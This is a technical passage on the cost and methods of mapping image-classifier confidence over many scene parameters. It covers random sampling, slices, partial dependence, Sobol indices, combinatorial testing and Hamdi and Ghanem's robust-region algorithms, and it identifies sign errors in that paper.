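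Knowing how the parameters combine can save much more. Suppose the confidence is a sum of terms that each depend on at most two of the eight parameters. The analyst can then map each of the 28 pairs of parameters while holding the other six at the same baseline values. Together, these maps determine the confidence at every combination of the tested values. With 180 values per parameter, this takes at most 907,200 images, or a minute and a half. Krieg and Ullrich list sums of this kind among the problems for which the work required can grow only as a power of n.

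*Algorithms and Complexity for some Multivariate Problems* shows that exponential growth is also avoidable for functions that multiply one factor per parameter. Abbas and Deny's product rule for rotation and resizing is a similar case, but it describes averages over many images, and the map of a single object may not be a product.

In a third kind of structure, the function depends on only a few weighted sums of the parameters. For example, lamp strength and camera exposure might affect the function only through the picture's overall brightness. An analyst who knows this can replace the two parameters with one. *Learning Functions of Few Arbitrary Linear Parameters in High Dimensions* covers the harder case in which the sums have to be learned from samples.

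A classifier's map need not have any of these structures. For the 3D orange in 3DB, the effect of the background depended on the zoom, so separate curves for the two parameters would not have captured it. An analyst can test whether pairs suffice by using the 28 pairwise maps to predict the confidence at random settings of all eight parameters, then comparing the predictions with the classifier's output. Accurate predictions would support using pairs for most of the space, although a small trap could still be an exception.

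### Why averages stay cheap

The average over the parameter space is much easier to estimate than the map. The analyst draws M settings at random, runs the classifier on each and calculates the share of right answers. If the true accuracy is a, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{M}} \le \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{M}}$$

With 10,000 samples, the standard error is at most 0.5 percentage points, so the estimate will be within about 1 point of the truth 95% of the time. This limit doesn't depend on the number of parameters, so the same 10,000 images, which take one second at the assumed rate, are enough for two parameters or for 80. Halving the error takes four times as many images. The same limit holds for the average confidence, because a quantity between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5.

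The samples must follow the distribution that the analyst wants to average over. For camera directions spread evenly over the viewing sphere, that means drawing the sine of the elevation uniformly instead of the elevation itself.

This result depends on choosing the points at random. If the analyst fixes the points in advance and wants a guarantee for every function with limited slope, the number of points needed to estimate the average grows exponentially, as it does for the map. Krieg and Ullrich's bound implies that at least (L/8e)ⁿ points are necessary. For L = 10, e = 0.1 and eight parameters, that is about 600 million points to guarantee the average to within 10 percentage points. *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* (2013) proves exponential growth for more general shapes of parameter space, and notes that choosing points adaptively doesn't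 help.

The two results are compatible because one is about guaranteeing a small error and the other is about getting one with high probability. For any fixed list of points, some function has its dips in the gaps between them, so the estimate for that function is badly wrong every time. A random list has gaps too, but they are in different places for each draw, so a large error on any given function is unlikely.

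Random sampling doesn't avoid this growth in cost for a full map. Krieg and Ullrich report that if the error must be small at every point, randomised methods can still need exponentially more tests as parameters are added, even for very smooth functions.

### How many random samples find a rare failure

A precise average can conceal a small failure region. If the region takes up a share p of the parameter space, the chance that M random samples all miss it is

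$$(1-p)^M \approx e^{-pM}$$

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, 2.718, and not the error.) This falls to 5% when pM is about 3, so it takes about 3/p samples to have a 95% chance of at least one hit:

| Share of the space that fails | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance that 10,000 samples all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 37% |
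| 0.001% | 300,000 | 90% |

The rule also works in reverse. If 10,000 random samples contain no failures, the analyst can say with 95% confidence that failures take up less than about 0.03% of the space. The classifier could still fail somewhere in that space, so this result can't establish the classifier's worst confidence.

The rule depends on n only through p. In the earlier example, the classifier misses the teapot in a 10° range of azimuth and a 10° range of elevation, whatever the other six parameters are. This region fills 1/36 × 1/36, or 1/1,296, of the space. About 3,900 random samples have a 95% chance of hitting it, while the grid of 100 million points has only an 8% chance, because almost every random sample has a new pair of angles.

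Random sampling loses this advantage if the failure region is narrow along all eight axes. A region 10° wide on each axis fills 1/36⁸ of the parameter space, so the rule gives 8.5 × 10¹² samples, which would take 27 years. A grid with 10° spacing guarantees a hit with a third as many samples.

*Combining Bayesian Optimization and Lipschitz Optimization* (2018) gives a matching result for functions of n parameters whose slope is at most L. A random point lands within e of the best value with probability at least on the order of (e/L)ⁿ, so random search is expected to need at most on the order of (L/e)ⁿ samples. It does need that many for the narrowest dips that the slope limit allows, so the number of samples still grows exponentially with n.

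Many failures are far larger than this. When Dong and colleagues varied six camera parameters at random, ResNet-50 misclassified more than half of the images, so a handful of samples would be enough to find an error. Random sampling needs many more images when the failures are rare, as an isolated semantic trap would be.

Finding a region also takes far fewer samples than outlining it. With 3/p samples, three fall inside the region on average. Three points are enough to show that the classifier fails there, but in eight dimensions they show almost nothing about the region's boundary or whether it connects to another region.

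### The limit of a flat page

Even with unlimited computing power, an analyst could not print an eight-parameter map as a single readable picture. A heat map shows two parameters, so showing a third requires a row of heat maps, one for each of its values.

A grid can therefore become too large to display before it becomes too large to compute. Three parameters with 180 values each need 5.8 million images, which take ten minutes at the assumed rate, but printing the results takes 180 heat maps. The coarse grid over eight parameters needs a million heat maps of 10 × 10 cells, one for each combination of the other six parameters. Looking at each for five seconds would take 58 days without a break.

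A faster classifier or renderer would ease the computing limit but wouldn't reduce the number of heat maps. A program can calculate the average or lowest confidence across the 100 million results, or count the connected failure regions on the grid, without drawing anything. But anyone who wants to see where those regions lie has to choose which parameters to put on the axes and what to do with the other six.

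## Slices, averages and random samples of larger spaces

To show eight parameters on a flat page, an analyst can fix six and plot the other two, average over six and plot the other two, or sample all eight at random and plot how successes and failures are distributed along each one. These methods lose different information, so the analyst can use one to check another.

### Slices through a baseline

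A slice is a map over one or two parameters, with all the others held at fixed values called the baseline. The maps over azimuth and elevation are slices too, because the camera's distance, the lighting and the background stay the same.

Slices of all 28 pairs of eight parameters require only about 907,000 images at 180 values per parameter. But each slice fixes the other six parameters at just one of 180⁶ (3.4 × 10¹³) possible settings. If all the slices share a baseline, every image differs from it in at most two parameters, so the slices can't show a failure that occurs only when three parameters change together.

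The chance that a slice shows a failure depends on how many of the fixed parameters the failure involves. If only azimuth and elevation matter, any slice over those two angles shows the whole failure region. If the failure also requires the lamp to be within a 10° range of directions, a slice with a randomly chosen lamp direction has a 1 in 36 chance of crossing the region. If each of the six fixed parameters must lie within such a range, the chance is about 1 in 2.2 billion.

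In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) measured a gap of this kind in models that answer questions about images. They made 20 altered versions of each photograph, using changes such as blur and lower contrast, and 20 of each question, using changes such as typing errors. Including the originals, this gives a 21 × 21 grid for each of 1,500 questions. The two edges of the grid where only the photograph or only the question changes work like one-parameter slices through the unaltered input.

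Qwen2.5-VL answered 540 of the questions correctly at every point along both edges of the grid, and the newer Qwen3-VL answered 658. Inside the grid, Qwen2.5-VL failed at least once on 29% of those questions and Qwen3-VL on 26%. Fewer than 0.6% of the inner cells were failures, so an average would barely have shown the problem. Blur and typing errors are not scene parameters, but the result shows that a model can pass every test along the edges and still fail on combinations.

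An analyst can check whether a slice depends on its baseline by redrawing it with the other six parameters at random settings. Twenty such slices take 648,000 images. If the failure region stays in the same place in all of them, the two plotted parameters probably determine it.

### Averages that come out flat

Instead of fixing the other parameters, the analyst can average over them. Statisticians call the result partial dependence. If S is the set of plotted parameters and C the set of all the others, then

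$$f_S(\mathbf{u}_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u}_C}\big[f(\mathbf{u}_S, \mathbf{u}_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} f\big(\mathbf{u}_S, \mathbf{u}_C^{(j)}\big)$$

The right-hand side uses M random settings of the other parameters. With M = 100, a heat map of 180 × 180 cells requires 3.24 million images, which takes a little over five minutes at 10,000 images per second. The standard error in each cell is at most 5 percentage points, by the same rule as for other random averages.

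Averages can hide a failure that depends on a combination of parameters. In an invented example, a camera and a lamp can each stand at four positions around a teapot. When the lamp is directly opposite the camera, the teapot is mostly a silhouette and the classifier's confidence drops to 0.1, while in every other arrangement it is 0.9.

| Lamp direction | Camera at 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° | Average |
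|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 90° | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 180° | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 270° | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Both averages are flat, although the classifier fails at a quarter of the combinations. A classifier that scored 0.7 everywhere would produce the same two curves. In a real example of a failure that depends on a combination, ResNet-18 missed the rendered orange against one mountain scene at twofold zoom.

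Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, give a similar example with a statistical model. They generated data in which the outcome rose with one variable when a second was positive and fell equally steeply when the second was negative. The partial dependence curve for the first variable was almost flat.

Goldstein and colleagues plot the M curves separately, one for each setting of the other variables, instead of averaging them. They call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves. In the teapot example, the four curves over camera position each dip to 0.1 at a different place. Plotting them separately requires no extra images, because the average is calculated from the same curves. Goldstein and colleagues also shift the curves to start from the same value, which makes differences in shape easier to see. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering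 Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) likewise recommends anchoring the curves at one point to reveal interactions.

For a two-parameter map, the same remedy produces M heat maps, too many to compare by eye. It is more practical to print a second heat map showing the lowest confidence in each cell. This will show many failures that the average hides, though it can still miss failures that occur only at settings outside those M.

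### Three million random poses per object

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) sampled all their parameters at random. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, judged by how realistic they looked and how well InceptionV3 recognised them. The models represent 30 ImageNet classes that a car might encounter in traffic, such as a school bus, a traffic light and an umbrella. InceptionV3 averaged 83.2% accuracy on 36 ordinary upright views of each object, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs.

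The pose has six parameters. Three set the object's horizontal position, vertical position and depth, and three set its rotation. Yaw turns an upright object about the vertical axis, pitch tips its nose up or down, and roll tips it sideways. Alcorn and colleagues drew all six uniformly from their ranges, keeping the object's centre inside the frame. They rendered one million poses of each object under each of three lighting levels, against a plain background.

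InceptionV3 classified a median of 3.09% of the poses correctly, with a range from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella. With three million samples per object, the sampling error is negligible.

Some of the vehicle classes are easy to confuse. ImageNet has separate classes for "minibus", "minivan", "police van" and "moving van", all of which had accuracies below 1%, and a few of those errors may be reasonable. But most of the failures can't be confusions of this kind, because the median object received 240 different wrong labels, counting only errors with a score of at least 0.7.

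Accuracy differed by a median of 2.29 percentage points between the most different lighting levels. Alcorn and colleagues correctly conclude that accuracy is low in any light. But 2.29 points is large relative to a median accuracy of 3.09%, so lighting may still strongly affect which poses the classifier gets right.

### Reading the distributions

Alcorn and colleagues plotted how the correct poses were distributed along each parameter. If the analyst draws a parameter u uniformly, Bayes' rule gives

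$$p(u \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{P(\text{correct} \mid u)\, p(u)}{P(\text{correct})} \propto P(\text{correct} \mid u)$$

The distribution of correct poses therefore has the same shape as the partial dependence curve for accuracy. One random sample gives these curves for every parameter. The correct poses were concentrated at a few rotation angles and at depths near the camera.

Errors with a score of at least 0.7 were spread almost evenly along every parameter. An even spread of all errors would be close to inevitable, because when 97% of poses fail, no value of a parameter can have more than about 3% above its even share of the failures. The high-scoring errors are only some of the failures, so their even spread is more informative.

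Even so, six flat distributions don't show that these errors fill the six-dimensional space evenly. In the teapot example, the failures are spread evenly over camera position and over lamp direction, yet they all lie where the two are opposite.

Slices can reveal such combinations. Alcorn and colleagues varied pitch and roll for 15 four-wheeled vehicles while keeping each object centred, at a fixed depth and with a yaw of 45°. At 83% of the sampled poses, InceptionV3 misclassified all 15 vehicles. The correctly classified poses formed small regions, and the result changed sharply as an object turned. Because all 15 vehicles shared these failures, a defect in one vehicle's model is unlikely to explain them, but the slice covers only one yaw and one depth.

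### Changing one parameter at a time

To measure the effect of each parameter, Alcorn and colleagues started from 100 correctly classified poses per object. They replaced one parameter at a time with 100 random values from its full range and kept the other five fixed. The table gives medians across objects. The last column is the smallest change that caused an error among the values tested:

| Parameter changed | Share misclassified | Smallest change causing an error |
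|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The figures in the last column are more likely to be too high than too low. One hundred random values over a full turn are 3.6° apart on average, so a closer failure could lie between them.

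These tests are one-parameter slices through baselines where the classifier succeeds. The classifier was correct on 17% to 58% of the poses in these slices, depending on the parameter, compared with about 3% in the whole space. A slice through a good baseline can therefore make a classifier look much more reliable than it is over the full range of poses. An analyst who centres the object and lights it well before drawing a map is choosing such a baseline.

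### Whether the poses are too extreme

Many of the sampled poses would rarely occur on a road, including upside-down buses, objects partly outside the frame and objects so far away that they look small. The ordinary upright views used distances of 4, 6 and 8 units, while the random samples spread depth evenly over 28 units. If the units are the same, at least six in seven samples lie outside the ordinary range of distances. The 3.09% is an average over this space of poses and doesn't estimate accuracy in traffic. The 46% that Dong and colleagues found with six random camera parameters was measured over different ranges, with different objects and a different network.

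But distance and position can't fully explain the failures. Alcorn and colleagues repeated the random sampling with five balls, which were just as likely as the vehicles to be far away or off-centre. The error rates were only 4%, 4% and 5% for three footballs, and 47% and 48% for a volleyball and a table-tennis ball. The wrong labels for those last two were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". A football may be easier to recognise at a distance than a minivan, but the contrast with the vehicles suggests that rotation causes many of the failures.

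A person might not recognise some of the poses either. Alcorn and colleagues say that people can recognise many of the misclassified images, but they did not test this in a controlled experiment. They also call assigning a class to an arbitrary pose "ill-posed". Ollikka and colleagues later found that people with unlimited time recognise almost all objects in unusual poses, though not in images this small or incomplete.

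To check whether the failures occur in reality, Alcorn and colleagues collected 150 photographs from the internet that InceptionV3 had misclassified, and rendered their 3D models in matching poses. InceptionV3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs of unusual poses. Such failures therefore exist in real photographs, but the agreement is weak evidence that the renders are realistic, because the network misclassifies almost any random pose. A more useful comparison used 56 pairs of photographs and matching renders on real backgrounds. The network gave both images in a pair the same label 71.4% of the time.

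### Whether the rotations are sampled evenly

*Revisiting the Continuity of Rotation Representations in Neural Networks* (2020) points out that drawing yaw, pitch and roll uniformly doesn't sample rotations uniformly. When an object's nose points straight up, yaw and roll turn it about the same axis, so many combinations of angles give the same pose. Samples therefore crowd around such poses, much as grid cells crowd near the top of the viewing sphere.

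*Approximation to uniform distribution in SO(3)* (2019) gives the correct weight for one set of three angles as the sine of the middle one. For yaw, pitch and roll, the equivalent weight is the absolute value of the cosine of the pitch. Sampling the angles uniformly puts the nose within 30° of vertical in a third of the samples, compared with only 13% when rotations are sampled uniformly.

The error is too small to change the conclusion. The average of |cos(pitch)| over a full turn is 2/π, so correct weighting can multiply the influence of any pose by at most π/2, or about 1.57. Even if every correctly classified pose received this maximum, the median accuracy would rise from 3.09% to only 4.9%.

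A new analysis can avoid the problem by drawing four numbers from a normal distribution and scaling them to a vector of length 1. This vector is a unit quaternion, a standard way to represent a rotation, and rotations drawn this way are uniformly distributed.

### Search, transfer and retraining

Alcorn and colleagues also searched for poses that would produce a chosen wrong label, such as making InceptionV3 call a bus a "fireboat". For each object, they used the 50 wrong labels most frequent in the random sample. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts. Gradient search succeeded in 92% when it estimated the slope by moving each parameter slightly in both directions.

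That result seems to contradict Engstrom and colleagues, whose gradient search did much worse than ten random draws. But here the search began from the best of 300 random poses, so it was less likely to start near a poor peak. It also used more images than the random search. Both methods had 100 steps, but a random step needs only one render, while estimating the slope takes 18 because the program represented each angle by two numbers, which gave nine parameters. A version that calculated slopes directly succeeded in only 32% of the attempts, but it used a different renderer, so that figure is hard to compare.

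Alcorn and colleagues selected 1,350 images per object that InceptionV3 had misclassified with a score of at least 0.9. AlexNet misclassified a median of 99.9% of these images, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These figures are weak evidence that errors transfer between networks, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, are more informative. It failed on 75.5% of the images that InceptionV3 had misclassified, but on only 19% of a sample that InceptionV3 had classified correctly.

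Training on failed poses helped mainly with the objects used in training. Alcorn and colleagues added images of these poses to AlexNet's training data, and its error on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven new objects from the same classes, the error fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network may have learned the details of the 30 models, or used the plain background as a clue. One 3D model per class is too few to show whether a wider range of models would fill the holes in a semantic map.

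### Sobol indices

A random sample can also show how much each parameter contributes to the variation in confidence. If the parameters are independent, f splits into a constant, a term for each parameter, a term for each pair, and so on:

$$f(\mathbf{u}) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(u_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(u_i, u_j) + \dots$$

The variance of f is then the sum of the variances of these terms. A Sobol index is one term's share of the total:

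$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid u_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid u_i, u_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)} - S_i - S_j$$

The numerator of $S_i$ is the variance of the partial dependence curve for parameter $i$. In the teapot example, both curves are flat, so camera position and lamp direction each have an index of 0. Their interaction has an index of 1, because it accounts for all the variance. The failure can therefore be detected from the indices but not from the averages, although the indices don't show where it is.

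Eight parameters have 255 indices, so analysts often calculate only each parameter's total index, which is the sum of all the indices that involve it. In the example, both totals are 1. A standard method estimates the eight single-parameter indices and the eight totals with N × (8 + 2) runs, or 10,000 images if N = 1,000.

Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos*, applied Sobol indices to a ResNet-18 that identifies defects in welds. They changed the brightness, rotation and tilt of one image in 1,000 random combinations, fitted a polynomial to the results and calculated the indices from it. Tilt alone accounted for 37% of the variance, brightness for 17% and rotation for 11%. Interactions accounted for the remaining 35%. Tilt's total index, which includes its interactions, was 0.69.

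They also tested a classifier that checks the emblems on BMW cars. They took 100 real photographs under varying light and at angles covering a full turn. Brightness alone had an index of 0.229, rotation alone 0.368, and their interaction 0.403. Separate curves for brightness and rotation would have left out about 40% of the variation. These figures are rough, since the fitted polynomial had a relative error of 0.23.

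A large index doesn't necessarily mean that a parameter causes errors. Bahr and colleagues analysed log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. On this scale, a rise from 0.99 to 0.999 is about as large as a rise from 0.5 to 0.91, even though it doesn't change the predicted class.

A small index doesn't rule out a semantic trap either. If the confidence is 0 in a trap that fills 0.1% of the space and 1 everywhere else, the trap adds only 0.001 to the variance, about as much as a harmless ripple with a standard deviation of 0.03.

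The same calculation works on parts of a network. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) replaces the classifier's score with the output of a single neuron and measures how much several simultaneous changes to an image contribute to that output.

### Covering every pair of values

Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, chooses tests so that every combination of values appears at least once for any t parameters. If n parameters have N values each, the number of these t-way combinations is $\binom{n}{t} N^t$, and combinatorial coverage is the share that the tests include:

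$$\text{coverage}_t = \frac{\text{number of different } t\text{-way combinations tested}}{\binom{n}{t} N^t}$$

Each test contains $\binom{n}{t}$ combinations, as *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) explains, so a few tests can cover a lot. Three parameters with two values each have 12 pairs of values, and four of the eight possible images include all of them:

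| Test | Light | Background | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bright | plain | near |
| 2 | bright | cluttered | far |
| 3 | dim | plain | far |
| 4 | dim | cluttered | near |

Two-way coverage is 100%, so these tests will reveal any failure that always occurs with a particular pair, such as dim light and a cluttered background. Three-way coverage is only 50%. If the classifier fails only when the light is dim, the background is cluttered and the object is far away, it passes all four tests.

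Covering every pair of values instead of every combination saves more tests as the number of parameters grows. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an example in which six tests cover every pair of values for ten two-valued parameters, which have 1,024 possible combinations.

The method also works at the resolution of a semantic map. Let a and b each run through the whole numbers from 0 to 180, and give parameter i, for i from 0 to 7, the value

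$$u_i = (a + i\,b) \bmod 181$$

Because 181 is prime, the values of any two parameters determine a and b, so every pair of values appears exactly once. If the parameters have only 180 values, the extra one can repeat any of the others. This design takes 32,761 images, while the 28 slices need about 907,000 to cover the same pairs. However, a failure is harder to interpret than in a slice because the other six parameters change from one image to the next.

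*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that the analyst must first divide continuous parameters into a finite set of values, so full coverage leaves the same gaps between values as a grid does.

Testing small combinations works well for ordinary software. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) reports that failures typically involve one or two parameters, and generally fewer than six. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) recommends the method for vision systems in cars, but adds random sampling because a failure may involve more parameters than the tests combine. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes methods that cover combinations of neurons, of labels or of regions in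 an image generator's internal space, instead of scene parameters.

Wan and Wang's complete grids show how many failures pairwise testing finds in two vision-language models. They treated the type and strength of the image change, and the type and strength of the text change, as four parameters. A set of 25 tests covers every pair of values. The table gives the share of vulnerable questions that different sets of 25 tests found, where a vulnerable question is one that passed along both edges of the grid but failed inside it:

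| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| To cover every pair of values | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| By where three other models had failed | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise tests did better than random ones but missed nearly half of the vulnerable questions. Wan and Wang explain that the failures occurred at particular combinations of all four parameters, which the pairwise tests often didn't include. The best method used complete grids from other models, with 400 inner cells for each question. A complete grid over eight scene parameters, with only ten values each, would require 100 million images per object and model.

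## Growing a robust region around one point

An analyst may not need the whole map. If a classifier recognises a teapot at one setting of eight parameters, it may be enough to know how far each parameter can move before recognition fails. To find these limits, Hamdi and Ghanem grow a box outwards from the starting point while the confidence stays high. A box is also easy to write down, because it needs only one range per parameter, such as azimuth from 20° to 80°, which makes sixteen numbers for eight parameters.

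They define a robust region around a starting point $\mathbf{u}_0$ as a box $\mathbb{D}$ that meets three conditions:

$$\mathbf{u}_0 \in \mathbb{D}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{u} \sim \mathbb{D}}[f(\mathbf{u})] \ge 1 - \epsilon_m, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[f(\mathbf{u})] \le \epsilon_v$$

The box must contain the starting point, and the confidence inside it must be high on average and vary little, within small tolerances $\epsilon_m$ for the mean and $\epsilon_v$ for the variation. Even a tiny box around a good starting point meets these conditions, so the size of the box depends on which of Hamdi and Ghanem's three algorithms is used.

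The same algorithms can grow a region of failure if 1 − f replaces f. (The printed definition of a failure region asks for a high variance, which must be a slip, since f and 1 − f have the same variance.)

### An interval with a penalty on its width

With one parameter, the box is an interval from a to b. Hamdi and Ghanem borrow an idea from software that locates activities in videos, and look for the interval with the largest area under f. Since f is positive, any widening adds area, and the interval would grow forever. They therefore add a penalty on the width and minimise

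$$L(a, b) = -\int_a^b f(u)\,du + \frac{\lambda}{2}(b - a)^2$$

Moving an end of the interval slightly changes the area in proportion to the confidence at that end, so the derivatives are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = f(a) - \lambda(b - a), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -f(b) + \lambda(b - a)$$

At each step, the algorithm subtracts the derivative times a learning rate η from each bound. A bound moves outwards if the confidence there is greater than λ times the width, and inwards if the confidence is less.

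The width w = b − a therefore changes by η[f(a) + f(b) − 2λw] per step. Because f is at most 1, this change is negative whenever w is above 1/λ, so the interval can't settle at a width greater than 1/λ, however good the classifier is. If the interval starts narrower than 1/λ and 2ηλ is at most 1, it never exceeds that width.

Hamdi and Ghanem set both λ and η to 0.1, so the limit is 10 units. They give starting points of 120, 140, 290 and 310 on the azimuth curve, which suggests the units are degrees. If so, the method can't report a robust region wider than 10° for an object the classifier recognises from every side.

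The limit would also explain their observation that the penalised method found different intervals when it started from different points in the same robust region. Where the confidence is 1 throughout, the interval extends only 5° to either side of its starting point, so starting at 120° and 140° gives intervals that don't overlap.

The interval can drift until it no longer contains the starting point, because each update moves its midpoint by η[f(b) − f(a)]/2, towards the endpoint with higher confidence.

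### Comparing the interval with its margins

The outer-inner method replaces the penalty with a comparison. It surrounds the interval with a slightly larger one, from A to B:

$$A = a - \frac{\alpha}{2}(b - a), \qquad B = b + \frac{\alpha}{2}(b - a)$$

With α = 0.05, the value that Hamdi and Ghanem used, each margin is 2.5% as wide as the interval. The aim is to make the area under f in the margins small relative to the area inside. A ratio is awkward to minimise, so they use Dinkelbach's technique, which replaces it with the difference between the outer area and λ times the inner area. (This λ is a different constant from the penalty.) In theory, λ should equal the best achievable ratio, but they set it to 1 for simplicity:

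$$L = \int_A^a f\,du + \int_b^B f\,du - \int_a^b f\,du = \int_A^B f\,du - 2\int_a^b f\,du$$

When a increases by a small amount, A increases by (1 + α/2) times that amount and B decreases by α/2 times it. The derivatives follow:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2f(a) - \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) f(A) - \frac{\alpha}{2} f(B)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -2f(b) + \left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{2}\right) f(B) + \frac{\alpha}{2} f(A)$$

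Where the confidence is 1 everywhere, the derivative for a is 2 − 1.025 − 0.025 = 0.95, so the interval grows without limit. It also keeps growing as the confidence falls. If the confidence is 0.5 at the left end, 0.4 just outside it and 1 at the right end, the derivative is still 0.565. The left end stops only if the confidence just outside it is almost twice the confidence at it, or if the confidence at the left end has fallen to about 3% of that at the right end. A dip to 0.3, where the classifier may well be wrong, doesn't stop the interval if the confidence recovers gradually on the other side.

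### Adding the slope

The gradient method also uses the slope of f at the ends. This requires access to the inside of the network and a renderer that can compute how the image changes with each parameter. Hamdi and Ghanem used the Neural Mesh Renderer, which was built for this purpose.

They set λ = α/β, where β is another constant, multiply L by β/α, and let α shrink to zero. The derivative for a then contains the term (β/α)[f(a) − f(A)]. Since A is αw/2 to the left of a, this term approaches (β/2)w f′(a), and the full derivatives become

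$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = \left(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\right) f(a) - \frac{\beta}{2} f(b) + \frac{\beta}{2} w f'(a)$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -\left(1 - \frac{\beta}{2}\right) f(b) + \frac{\beta}{2} f(a) + \frac{\beta}{2} w f'(b)$$

(The paper prints a plus sign before f(b) in the equation for a. Its own previous line has a minus, and a mirror image of the curve would give different answers with a plus.)

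Hamdi and Ghanem report that access to gradients improves the regions, but they set β to 0.0009, so the slope has little influence. If the interval is 100° wide and confidence falls by 0.05 per degree, the slope term is about 0.002.

An invented curve shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose the confidence is 1 from 60° to 120° and falls evenly to 0 at 40° and at 140°. The table shows where each method ends after 800 steps from 90°, with the published settings and angles in degrees:

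| Method | Interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Penalised | 85° to 95° | 10° |
| Outer-inner | 40.5° to 139.5° | 99° |
| Gradient | 42° to 138° | 97° |
| Actual range with confidence above 0.5 | 50° to 130° | 80° |

The outer-inner interval has a mean confidence of about 0.81. An analyst who required a mean of 0.9 would have to reject it, but the updates don't include the required mean or the permitted variance.

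### From an interval to a box

The box has width $r_i = b_i - a_i$ along each of its n parameters. It has 2n flat faces, and moving a face changes the volume under f by the integral of f over that face. With one parameter, a face is a single point, so one run of the classifier gives the integral exactly. With two parameters, a face is a line segment, and with three, it is a rectangle.

Hamdi and Ghanem estimate these integrals with the trapezoid rule, which uses only the corners. Let $V_i$ be the product of all the widths except $r_i$, and let $F_i^-$ and $F_i^+$ be the mean confidence at the corners of the lower and upper face for parameter i. For the penalised method, the derivatives are then

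$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_i} \approx V_i F_i^- - \lambda r_i, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b_i} \approx -V_i F_i^+ + \lambda r_i$$

When n = 1, $V_i$ is 1 and these reduce to the earlier formulas. The paper's general formula has the opposite sign on both λ terms, although its formulas for one and two parameters are correct.

The sign affects both how far and in which direction a side moves. For a box 20° wide in azimuth and 10° high in elevation, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 at its two left corners, the derivative is 10 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 20 = 6, so the left side moves out by 0.6°. With the printed sign, the derivative is 10 and the side moves out by 1°. If the confidence at both corners were 0, the correct formula would move the side in by 0.2°, while the printed one would move it out by 0.2°, further into the failure region.

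The pseudocode for the outer-inner method has another mistake. It defines the widths as a − b instead of b − a, which reverses every update when n is even. Both mistakes are probably typos, since the published boxes do grow, but anyone who implements the method from the paper needs to correct them.

Even with the right signs, the penalty no longer limits the size when n = 2. For a square box, the terms balance when the mean confidence at the corners of each side equals λ, regardless of the box's width. With λ = 0.1, the box grows until the confidence at its corners averages 0.1.

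Units matter as well. $V_i$ multiplies one width when n = 2 and seven when n = 8. For the outer-inner method, if the confidence is 1 everywhere, each end moves out by

$$\eta\, V_i \left[2 - (1 + \alpha)^n\right]$$

With eight parameters and the published settings, one step would push each end of a box 2 units wide in every direction out by 6.7 units. The same step would move each end of a box 0.1 units wide by about five billionths of a unit. Dividing each update by $V_i$ would correct this disparity.

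The bracket causes a different problem in larger spaces. With α = 0.05, (1 + α)ⁿ first exceeds 2 at n = 15, so with 15 or more parameters the box shrinks even if the classifier is perfectly confident everywhere. The margins are thin along each axis, but in 15 dimensions their combined volume exceeds that of the box inside them. Lowering α to 0.01 postpones the problem to 70 parameters.

### What 800 steps cost

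A box has 2ⁿ corners. The penalised method runs the classifier once per corner at each step. The outer-inner method also needs the corners of the larger box, so it takes 2ⁿ⁺¹ runs. The gradient method takes 2ⁿ runs and as many backward passes, the calculations that give the slopes. Hamdi and Ghanem used 800 steps, which gives these totals for one starting point:

| Parameters | Penalised | Outer-inner | Grid, 180 values each |
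|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 3,200 | 180 |
| 2 | 3,200 | 6,400 | 32,400 |
| 3 | 6,400 | 12,800 | 5.8 million |
| 8 | 204,800 | 409,600 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | 839 million | 1.7 billion | 1.3 × 10⁴⁵ |

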